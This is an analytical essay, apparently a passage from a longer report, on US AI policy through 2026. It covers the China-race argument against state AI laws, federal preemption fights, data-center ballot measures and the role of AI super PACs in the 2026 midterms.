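Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this trade the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He rejects the three premises he says it depends on: that rules cause enough delay to matter, that a lead won by skipping them lasts, and that getting ahead without safeguards makes a country safer.

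### Do rules slow AI companies?

Some rules clearly delay companies or raise their costs. Abiri recounts that the Chinese company Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot ERNIE Bot while regulators completed a security assessment. He also accepts that the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

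His counterexamples come mostly from other industries. The American drug regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after drug companies began paying fees to fund its reviews. Companies that tested products under the British financial regulator's supervision won approval 40% faster than usual, though the regulator chose who took part and may have picked the best prepared. These cases show that a well-run regulator can work quickly, but they aren't evidence that AI rules would speed anyone up.

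Some of the most useful cost figures for companies building the most powerful models are for a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed in 2024 and never completed. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, calculated from the government's estimate that each company would spend about 333 hours a year on it. Industry groups called the government's estimate too low. When Rinehart asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers, the highest estimate was 1,140 hours for the first year. The head of a payments company guessed that the rule could cost a company up to $815,500 a year. The heaviest duties in California's and New York's frontier AI laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $815,500 would be less than 0.2% of revenue for even the smallest of them.

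Delay matters more in a race than the hours and dollars a company spends on compliance. A company can write a safety report while it trains its next model without losing time, but it can't release a model while it waits for a regulator's approval. Unclear liability could also make a company hold a model back. The race argument's first step is therefore convincing for licensing but much weaker for disclosure, which is most of what states have required of frontier developers.

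Crenshaw and Richards (2025) produced far larger figures for the US Chamber of Commerce. They estimated that applying Colorado's 2024 AI law nationwide could eliminate up to 713,000 jobs and $53.7 billion in output by 2030, or about 0.15% of the economy. They based the estimate on another group's projection that the law would lower productivity by 1%. Much of the cost would fall on businesses that use AI, such as employers and lenders. Slower adoption could hurt the economy, but that is a different problem from losing a race to build superintelligence.

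### Do different state rules slow them more?

The industry's largest figure comes from CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025). Trevor Wagener, chief economist of this technology trade group, estimated that the federal government would gain $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. Of that, $39 billion would come from cheaper contractors and $561 billion from higher tax revenue.

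Wagener got the $561 billion by crediting preemption with everything AI was forecast to add to the economy, as if AI would add nothing while state laws remained. For contractors, he assumed only that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20%. If the same assumed 20% increase applied to tax revenue from AI, preemption would account for about $94 billion of the $561 billion. In another version of the estimate, Wagener put the total gain at no more than $269 billion.

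CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It warned that a company might have to certify one model for California and another for New York, but did not name two laws that would require this. The states' approaches to frontier models have become more alike, and the strictest bills have failed. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compared six state bills and found the same four duties in all of them: write a safety plan, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them.

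The New York and California laws cover the same developers, though New York's has a few more exceptions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). New York amended its law to match California's more closely, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. New York still gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California normally gives them 15 days, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Illinois also requires a yearly independent audit. A company could meet all three requirements by reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor, so it would pay for the strictest version of each rule rather than for fifty separate programs.

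Crenshaw and Richards's better objection is that national companies end up following the strictest state's rules, so California's legislature can set policy for people in Texas who never voted for it. That complaint is reasonable whether or not the US is competing with China on AI.

### Does China gain?

On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Abiri concludes that any lead won by skipping rules would disappear within months. Defenders of the race argument can reply that a short lead makes each month more valuable. If the American lead is six months, a rule that delays every model by a week would use up about 4% of it, while a wait like Baidu's would use up all of it. The race argument is therefore a serious objection to slow licensing if a brief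 lead could be decisive.

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1, David Sacks wrote that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's AI order because it had "hamstrung" American companies. But DeepSeek had caught up in a country with stricter rules than Biden's, so its success is poor evidence that regulation makes a country fall behind. Since 2023, China has required security assessments for many public AI services, though officials dropped a broader licensing requirement from the draft rules.

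The Trump administration has also slowed American companies for security reasons. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the government blocked non-US citizens from using two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Mythos had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The order immediately cut off foreign customers, which a requirement to publish a safety plan does not do.

### California's SB 1047

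The race argument against a state law had its first big test in 2024, when Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down, and it would have created a state board to oversee the models.

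The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website opposing SB 1047. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the firm used the site to claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI development" and to offer Californians a form letter to send to their representatives. OpenAI (2024) argued more mildly in a letter to Wiener that federal rules would help America keep its advantage "against countries like China". Apart from the China argument, OpenAI also warned that companies might leave California.

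Meta and Representative Nancy Pelosi also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk and the Center for AI Safety supported it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). According to Roll Call, a group of California Democrats in Congress objected that methods for measuring AI risks were still "in their infancy" and that the bill endangered the state's economy.

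Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He did not mention China in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). He objected that the bill covered models because of their size, even if no one used them for anything risky, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He said states had a role in addressing the technology's national security risks, and that a California-only approach might be warranted if Congress did nothing.

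Newsom may have had reasons for vetoing SB 1047 that he left out of his veto message. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, says Andreessen Horowitz ran the most public campaign against it but may not have had the most political influence. Newsom's later actions are better evidence of his reasons. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, a lighter bill from Wiener. It has no shutdown requirement, and developers mainly have to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Chinese models had come closer to American ones by then, so if Newsom had been worried mainly about China, he should have been less willing to sign. The bill's lighter requirements better explain why he did.

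### The ban that the Senate removed 99 to 1

In May 2025 House Republicans passed a budget bill that would ban most state regulation of AI for ten years. Sacks defended the ban as the "America First position" and said light federal rules would help America in "winning the AI race", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, had argued that month that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

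Republicans chose the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, but every provision in such a bill must mainly concern federal money. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband funding. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, argued that the new wording probably put the whole $42.5 billion program at risk, not just an extra $500 million. That risk gave states that cared little about AI laws a reason to object.

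The ban's opponents agreed on little else:

- **State officials.** Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked the Senate to drop it. Forty attorneys general from both parties had already objected.
- **Child-safety groups.** Common Sense Media and others feared that it would block laws on chatbots and social media.
- **Artists.** Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices, and the ban threatened it.
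- **Populists.** Josh Hawley and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon saw it as a gift to technology companies.
- **Safety advocates.** They did not want to lose state safety laws while Congress had passed none. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called a ten-year ban too blunt.

In the last days of June, Cruz agreed with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, to shorten the ban to five years and exempt laws on child safety and artists' likenesses, as long as those laws did not burden AI too much. Critics said that this condition would defeat the exemptions. Blackburn then abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. Early on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, with Cruz in the majority and Thom Tillis of North Carolina opposed.

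### What explains the vote

The 99 senators who voted against the ban can't all have doubted that America was competing with China, so the vote is weak evidence of who believed in a race. The count also makes the ban look more unpopular than it was. Once Blackburn withdrew, the ban was going to lose, and senators who had favored it gained nothing by voting for it.

Bargaining explains much of the margin. Republicans held 53 seats and wanted to pass the whole bill within days. If every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans could defeat it, and the leadership had no reason to risk Trump's tax cuts over AI. Counts of Republican votes from before the deal collapsed would test this explanation. If nearly all Republicans were ready to accept the five-year version, the ban came much closer to passing than the final vote margin implies.

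The federalism explanation is that senators were defending the states' right to make their own laws, which fits the governors' letter. But senators with this motive should oppose preemption even in exchange for strong federal rules, and some opponents of the ban mainly disliked getting nothing in return. A vote on a bill with strict federal safety rules and full preemption would separate the two groups.

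Salience is harder to judge because few voters chose candidates on AI in 2025, but many cared about children's safety, and musicians are an important constituency in Tennessee. Tillis announced two days before the vote that he would not run again, and Blackburn announced a campaign for governor five weeks after it. Both facts are consistent with voters influencing how senators voted, but two cases are weak evidence. Records of calls and letters would help, especially if they showed that senators changed their minds after hearing from constituents rather than governors.

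The most likely account combines these explanations. Organized groups made the compromise too politically damaging for Blackburn by linking an obscure provision to concerns about children and musicians. Her decision mattered because the Republican majority was small, and the pressure to finish the bill turned a close contest into a lopsided vote.

### The defense bill and the advertising campaign

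Republican leaders tried again within five months, this time hoping to use the annual defense bill. The Center for American Progress dates reports of the new attempt to November 17, 2025. Trump publicly supported them, warning that China would easily catch up without one federal standard. CCIA published its $600 billion estimate during this fight and said preemption would help America "beat China in the AI race".

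Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave money to a super PAC called Leading the Future. That November, an affiliated group announced a $10 million advertising campaign for a national AI law. The super PAC's leaders also attacked Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, saying that laws like his would help China win.

Neither effort achieved its goal. Republican governors and populists objected again, and congressional leaders left preemption out of the defense bill. The bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats could have blocked it on their own, and this defeat is therefore weak evidence of what Republicans wanted. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December, but only after getting changes that brought it closer to California's law. The industry may therefore have gained more from negotiating over the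 details than from warning voters about China.

### Trump's order against state laws

Trump then acted without Congress. In an order signed on December 11, 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). States with "onerous" AI laws would also lose access to broadband money left over after they had built their networks. California had the most to lose because it had enacted more AI regulations since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

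Trump asked his advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress but told them to leave state child-safety laws alone, apparently because child-safety groups had helped defeat the ban in July. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), replied that a president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws.

Colorado is the best evidence that the order worked. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". However, Colorado might have changed the law anyway, because Polis had doubts about the original when he signed it and the state had already delayed it after businesses complained.

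A month later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that other states were increasingly regulating AI. In Connecticut, CCIA asked Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

### The preemption bills of 2026

Supporters of preemption changed their proposal in 2026. They had previously asked Congress to block state laws without putting much in their place. In January, a coalition led by Americans for Prosperity asked for a temporary freeze while Congress wrote national rules, and called regulatory fragmentation a threat to national security (*Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations*, 2026). In March, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard".

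Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours and that unions and consumer groups opposed it. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group told Roll Call the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

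In July the two sponsors introduced the much narrower FRONTIER Act. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and it would have stopped states from adding duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still have protected minors and regulated businesses that use AI. By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but the full House had voted on none, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

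After Democrats won the House, Trahan changed the preemption clause again, proposing "floor preemption" on November 19. Federal law would replace weaker state laws and leave stronger ones in place. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Companies would still face different rules in different states, and someone would have to decide which laws counted as stronger.

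In less than six months, Trahan went from supporting a three-year freeze on state AI rules to supporting a federal minimum standard. China's position in AI changed little in that time, but she could now expect a Democratic majority in Congress. Trump could still veto her bill.

### Where preemption stands in December 2026

Congress has passed no law that broadly overrides state AI laws. In July, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement suggesting that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict, but EPIC says the agency lacks that power. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, also argues that some state proposals could violate the Constitution because they would burden developers in other states so heavily. Colorado's rewrite of its law removed an early chance for a court to test the administration's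 case.

| State law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Requires frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Has similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds yearly independent audits for large developers | Signed in July 2026 |
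| Colorado's replacement law | Relies mainly on notices about the use of AI | Signed in May 2026 |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Regulates AI broadly | Signed in 2026 |

The dates for the three frontier laws come from KPMG. The next Congress is unlikely to remove these laws, because Democrats will control both chambers and the main frontier safety bills of late 2026 would leave stronger state laws in place. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) also expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks a federal standard has become more likely.

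## Populist pressure, data centers and the 2026 elections

In November 2026, people in dozens of American towns voted on data centers, and almost everywhere they chose to restrict them. Voters rarely get such a direct say on AI policy; preemption and export licenses for Nvidia's chips, for example, are not put to a referendum. Some voters were opposing AI and the people who own it, while others were worried about their power bills or about having a data center near their homes.

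### What AI populism is

The technology writer Jasmine Sun's spring 2026 essay *AI populism's warning shots* defined AI populism as a worldview that treats AI as "an elite political project to be resisted". In this view, out-of-touch billionaires build AI and push it onto an unwilling public so they can lay people off and watch them more closely. Sun wrote that AI populists don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful or driverless taxis are a little safer, but object to how these products change society.

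Three other views often lead people to support the same policies:

| View | Main objection | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| AI populism | A few rich people are imposing AI on everyone else | A real say over AI, and a share of the gains |
| Safety concern | AI could cause a catastrophe, whoever owns it | Proof that developers can control their systems |
| Local land-use objection | This project would bring noise, higher bills or dry wells | Moving the project or fixing the problem |
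| Ordinary support for regulation | AI companies need rules, as banks and drug companies do | Workable rules |

One person can hold all four, but a change that eases one concern may leave another as strong as before or make it stronger. If a developer moves its project to the next county, a neighbor who feared the noise can relax, while an AI populist is as angry as before. If researchers solved alignment, safety advocates would have much less to worry about, but populists might worry more, because an AI that reliably obeys its owners makes those owners more powerful.

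Sun thinks safety groups misjudged the public. For years they talked almost exclusively about existential risk, and when she told some of them in early 2025 that she was interested in jobs, they brushed her off. She also found that many people group OpenAI and Anthropic together as "Big Tech". If so, Anthropic gets little public credit for supporting stricter rules than its competitors do.

The anger has sometimes turned violent. In spring 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail into Sam Altman's home. In Indiana, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a local councilman who had approved a data center, and left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". Sun did not claim to know what motivated Altman's attacker, but the man had voiced both safety concerns and populist anger, writing about existential risk and calling AI executives psychopaths who were gambling with children's lives.

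### Left and right

On the left, Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, joined Bernie Sanders in March 2026 in proposing a national pause on new data centers until Congress passes safeguards. On the right, Fortune (2025) reported that Josh Hawley and other Republicans objected to the unchecked spread of data centers and to rising electricity rates while Trump was promoting construction. Steve Bannon, who fought the ban on state AI laws, also signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence.

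Populists on the left and right both blame technology executives for decisions whose consequences fall on workers and families, and neither side wants Congress to stop states from acting. But Sanders wants to tax the rich and share out the gains, while Hawley and Bannon talk more about protecting families and the nation. The right is also in an awkward position because Trump, the leader of its own party, is the country's most prominent supporter of data centers.

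This makes the alliance better at blocking proposals than at passing them. It helped defeat the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its members only had to agree to oppose. They would find it much harder to agree on a tax or a new federal agency.

Sun also noticed that people use AI to justify policies they already wanted. Sanders, for example, cites it as a new reason for single-payer health care or a billionaire tax. Populists can apply the AI argument as flexibly as the industry applies the China one. Sun calls "because AI" the new "because China", which echoes Samm Sacks's remark about how Washington works.

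Unease about technology goes well beyond AI. Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that candidates once promised voters rural broadband and laptops for every student. In 2026 Marsha Blackburn, running for governor of Tennessee, promised to keep cell phones out of schools "from bell to bell", one of the few ideas she shared with New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul.

### How a distant technology became a local issue

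States competed for data centers until recently. Susan Bourgeois got her first data center pitch 15 minutes after she was appointed to run Louisiana's economic development agency, according to *Data centers are expensive, unpopular* (Mathur and Sharma, 2026). Supporters promised growth and tax revenue to places that had seen little of either.

Public opinion then turned quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes a swing from cautious optimism to largely negative views, with worries about electricity rates, water and jobs in both parties. In a Politico poll from January 2026, 37% of people said they would support a data center within three miles of their home and 28% said they would oppose it. By late August, support had fallen to 24% and opposition had risen to 41%. Gallup's May survey, which Newsweek cites, found that seven in ten Americans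 opposed a data center in their community. The two polls probably differ partly because of their answer options, since about a third of Politico's respondents neither supported nor opposed the idea.

**Electricity bills** are the most common complaint about data centers. A large data center can use as much power as a city, and if the utility has to build new plants and lines, other customers may pay for some of them. *Data Center Doldrums*, by pollster Lundry (2026), analyzes a survey by the polling firm TrueDot.ai alongside other polls. In that survey, 23% named higher bills as their main worry about data centers. Harm from AI itself and strain on the power grid tied for second at 15%, followed by water use at 13%. In Texas, 76% of voters expected a new local data center to raise their bill.

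E&E News' *What do people know about data centers* reports that support among people open to a local project halved when the question added just $10 to their monthly energy bill. But people may mention bills because they are an easy reason to give. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* describes a November 2025 survey that asked 1,000 Americans about a data center, a petrochemical plant, a car factory and a large warehouse. The survey's designer, Stephen Ansolabehere, concluded that people judge data centers as they judge other big industrial projects. Their sense of what a project would do to local life mattered more than electricity prices.

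Concerns about water seem easier to change. The Rainey Center, a policy group, found that support rose by a net 31 points when it told voters that modern data centers recycle water. Respondents heard no opposing arguments, so a company making this case at a public meeting would probably see a smaller effect.

Tax breaks for data centers turn objections about costs and land use into a populist complaint about fairness. Larry Huynh, a Democratic consultant, told Newsweek that builders got tax breaks while voters paid higher bills, which left people feeling that the companies had "worked the system".

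**Data centers** are also a visible part of AI. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". When moderators explained that data centers make GPS and Netflix possible, some participants replied that those already worked fine and asked why more data centers should be built. Lundry points out that people can vote down a 200-acre campus next to their subdivision, which they can't do with grocery prices.

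A Stockton University poll of New Jersey voters helps separate local objections to data centers from broader ones. Voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So about 25% of these voters objected to a data center in their town without objecting to data centers in general. Their answers don't show that they are AI populists, though some of the 40% who opposed data centers nationally may be.

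TrueDot's survey is better evidence of populism. When TrueDot asked what had affected people's votes, 28% chose "politicians aren't listening" and 23% chose the facilities themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, similarly said voters felt that the world was moving faster and slipping out of their control, and were not angry about one specific thing AI was doing.

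### Politicians who changed their minds, and the rules that followed

In 2025 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, said his state would be the global center for Google's AI data centers. During his 2026 reelection campaign he made Texas the second state to pause data center construction, according to PBS News' *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms*. His Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called the pause an election-year ploy, and Abbott lost the election. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had also welcomed the industry, won his election after he began telling voters that they didn't want "reckless" data centers in their communities.

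The primaries had already given politicians reasons to worry about opposition to data centers. Washington Examiner's *Over 70% of people hate local AI data centers* reported that in Kansas, Cindy Holscher won the Democratic nomination for governor against a candidate who took a centrist position on data centers. But that opposition was not enough to defeat Ty Masterson in the Republican primary, even though his stance was similar to the losing Democrat's and he was attacked over tax incentives he had supported.

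Congress did less than the states. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio sponsored the Ratepayer Protection Act to stop households and small businesses from paying for grid upgrades that data centers need, but it failed to pass. Voters seem to have wanted something like it. In a Rainey Center poll, 61% said Congress should turn the industry's voluntary pledge into law, and only 15% thought the pledge was enough.

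In February 2026 the city council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the November ballot. The developer's deal reportedly fell through over the summer, but about 80% of voters still voted to overturn the rezonings.

Lundry tracked 47 such measures in 10 states, including 21 in Ohio, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46. Ballotpedia, an election encyclopedia that Mills cites, counted 41 contests, of which that side won 40. The exception in both lists is Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a requirement for an independent review of large industrial projects.

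| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
| General rule on zoning or approvals | 5 | 51% |
| Conditions on a tax break | 1 | 87% |

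Lundry's figures suggest that voters were objecting to land use more than to AI. They voted by huge margins against data centers they could picture, but barely supported general procedures that didn't mention data centers. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek event that Democratic and Republican areas voted in much the same way.

These landslides exaggerate the national mood, though. Only about 260,000 people voted on them, and many lived where opponents were already organized enough to get a measure onto the ballot. Mamo warned against treating the results as a national mandate, because some parts of the country still want the investment.

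### Who won in November

Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, three popular states for data centers that Republicans had controlled for years. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that all three winners ran on hard-line data center platforms. Hinojosa beat Abbott in Texas after promising to halt new approvals, and Amy Acton won in Ohio. Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026) reports that all three have promised moratoriums on new construction. If they keep those promises, three large states will slow the building of AI infrastructure while the federal government is trying to speed it up.

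In the Senate races, data centers and AI money came up in different ways:

| State | Winner | Loser | Where AI came in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown (D) | Jon Husted (R) | Brown's ads called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" |
| South Carolina | Annie Andrews (D) | Darline Graham (R) | Andrews called her "Data Center Darline"; AI super PACs spent millions on Graham |
| Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed (D) | Mike Rogers (R) | A conservative AI group spent just over $1 million on Rogers |
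| Maine | Troy Jackson (D) | Susan Collins (R) | The same group spent $810,000 on Collins |
| Iowa | Josh Turek (D) | Ashley Hinson (R) | The same group spent $171,000 on Hinson |
| Kansas | Adam Hamilton (D) | Roger Marshall (R) | AI groups spent $81,000 on Marshall |
| Nebraska | Pete Ricketts (R) | Dan Osborn (independent) | An AI safety super PAC backed Ricketts in his primary |

Most of the spending figures come from *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026). The conservative group is Alliance for a Better Future.

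Ohio looks like the best evidence that the data center issue can sway voters, though there was much more to the race. Lundry reports that by August the Senate Republicans' campaign committee was describing data centers in a memo as an anchor around Husted's neck. Brown accused Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state companies, and won by about five points. But Brown had also held Ohio's other Senate seat for 18 years, and the cryptocurrency industry spent more than $64 million to stop him.

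### What the exit polls asked

Whether this was a "data center election" depends heavily on the question. The table paraphrases each one.

| Survey | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How much did AI and data centers matter to your vote for Congress? | 23% crucial, 33% a major factor |
| AP Voter Poll | How much did AI data centers matter to your vote? | About 25% crucial |
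| NBC News and CBS News exit polls | Would you want a data center in your community? | 76% opposed |
| NBC News, October | What is the most important issue facing the country? | 3% AI data centers |
| TrueDot, October 29 | What is the most important issue in your vote? | 3% data centers, 14th of 15 |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove your vote? | 1% AI, last on the list |

On the first question, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. NBC asked the same about other issues, and the shares were higher for government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) took the 56% as confirmation of its title, but the ranking is more informative than the percentage when voters call almost every issue a major factor.

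TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two halves. It asked the first half how much candidates' positions on data centers influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the second half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. In this half, 33% said that data centers had influenced them. OpenAI paid for the survey and would probably have preferred the lower number, but because the split was random, the 24-point difference is hard to explain by anything except the wording.

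The finding that 76% of voters opposed a local data center is better evidence of what they thought than of how they voted. NBC and CBS have traditionally shared one exit poll, so their matching figures may come from the same survey. But the AP Voter Poll also found about three-quarters opposed, and it covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). CBS found that 87% of Democrats, 78% of independents and 62% of Republicans were opposed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) adds that most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans who opposed data centers still voted Republican. Data centers were a low priority for those Republicans when they voted.

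Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, found the same gap between voters' opinions on AI and its importance to their vote. AI came last among the reasons people gave for their vote. But when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after winning, voters put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. A politician could reasonably conclude that regulating AI would be popular and that ignoring it would lose few votes.

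### What the super PACs got for their money

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Most of the money came from two networks with opposing goals. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard in place of state laws. Its main donors are Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million together. Public First, which has significant support from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

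Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had helped defeat a sponsor of AI regulation without getting an opponent of regulation elected. Axios reported in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that the industry's spending had also made AI a more visible issue.

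The network then became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), which Sataua cites, reports that by October 26 the network had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races and had $34 million left. It ended up spending about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. In October Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

An overall win rate for either network would be misleading, because a super PAC can raise its rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which claimed a success rate of about 92%. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half its money went to candidates who lost.

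Seven of the closer races in Sataua's and White's tallies give a fairer picture:

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Backed Graham (R): lost | |
| Nebraska Senate | | Backed Ricketts (R): won |
| Florida's 25th District | Backed Moskowitz (D): won | Backed Singer (R): lost |
| Montana's 1st District | Backed Flint (R): lost | |
| North Carolina's 1st District | Backed Buckhout (R): lost | |
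| Alabama's 2nd District | | Backed Marques (R): lost |
| Colorado's 8th District | | Opposed Evans (R): won |

In these races, Leading the Future was on the winning side in one of four and Public First in two of four, too small a difference to mean much with so few races. The candidate's party explains the results much better. Across both networks, the side they supported won one of six races when the candidate was a Republican and two of two when the candidate was a Democrat.

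The AI groups' losses in November are weak evidence that voters were punishing candidates for taking AI money, because Republican money generally did badly. PaidForPolitics' *Scorecard* (2026), a tally of federal filings, found that 44% of all outside spending in decided general-election races backed the winner. The share was 3% for the Senate Republicans' main super PAC and 4% for the House Republicans', compared with 100% and 91% for their Democratic counterparts.

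South Carolina may be an exception because Andrews made the AI groups' money a campaign issue. Graham received between $4.1 million and $4.8 million from these groups, by different counts, and lost by 51.1% to 46.7%. The ads it paid for may have helped Graham, but Andrews used the source of the money to give her a nickname.

### Did AI cost candidates their seats?

Newsweek made the boldest claim, saying the day after the election that the lawmakers most in favor of AI were the most likely to lose. It reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost were AI "boosters" on its scorecard.

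The figure can't support that conclusion without the share of boosters among Republicans who won similar seats. In a hypothetical example, 60 House Republicans held seats that Democrats could realistically win, and 15 of them lost.

| Boosters among the 45 winners | Boosters who lost | Non-boosters who lost | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 (60%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | Boosters did much worse |
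| 39 (87%) | 13 of 52 (25%) | 2 of 8 (25%) | No difference |
| 43 (96%) | 13 of 56 (23%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | Boosters did better |

Finding 13 boosters among the 15 losers is consistent with all three rows. The middle row is quite plausible, because Republicans in Congress leaned toward the booster end of Newsweek's data center ratings on average. Even in the first row, chance alone would leave two or fewer non-boosters among the losers about one time in 20. A real difference could also have another cause, such as boosters representing more suburban districts. A proper test would compare how far the vote fell since 2024 for boosters and for other Republicans in districts with similar voters and similarly strong challengers.

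Newsweek's Senate figure misstates two of five as 60%. It also names Ashley Hinson of Iowa as one of the two boosters, but she was a House member running for an open Senate seat, not an incumbent senator. That leaves Husted as the only defeated senator whom Newsweek named as a booster.

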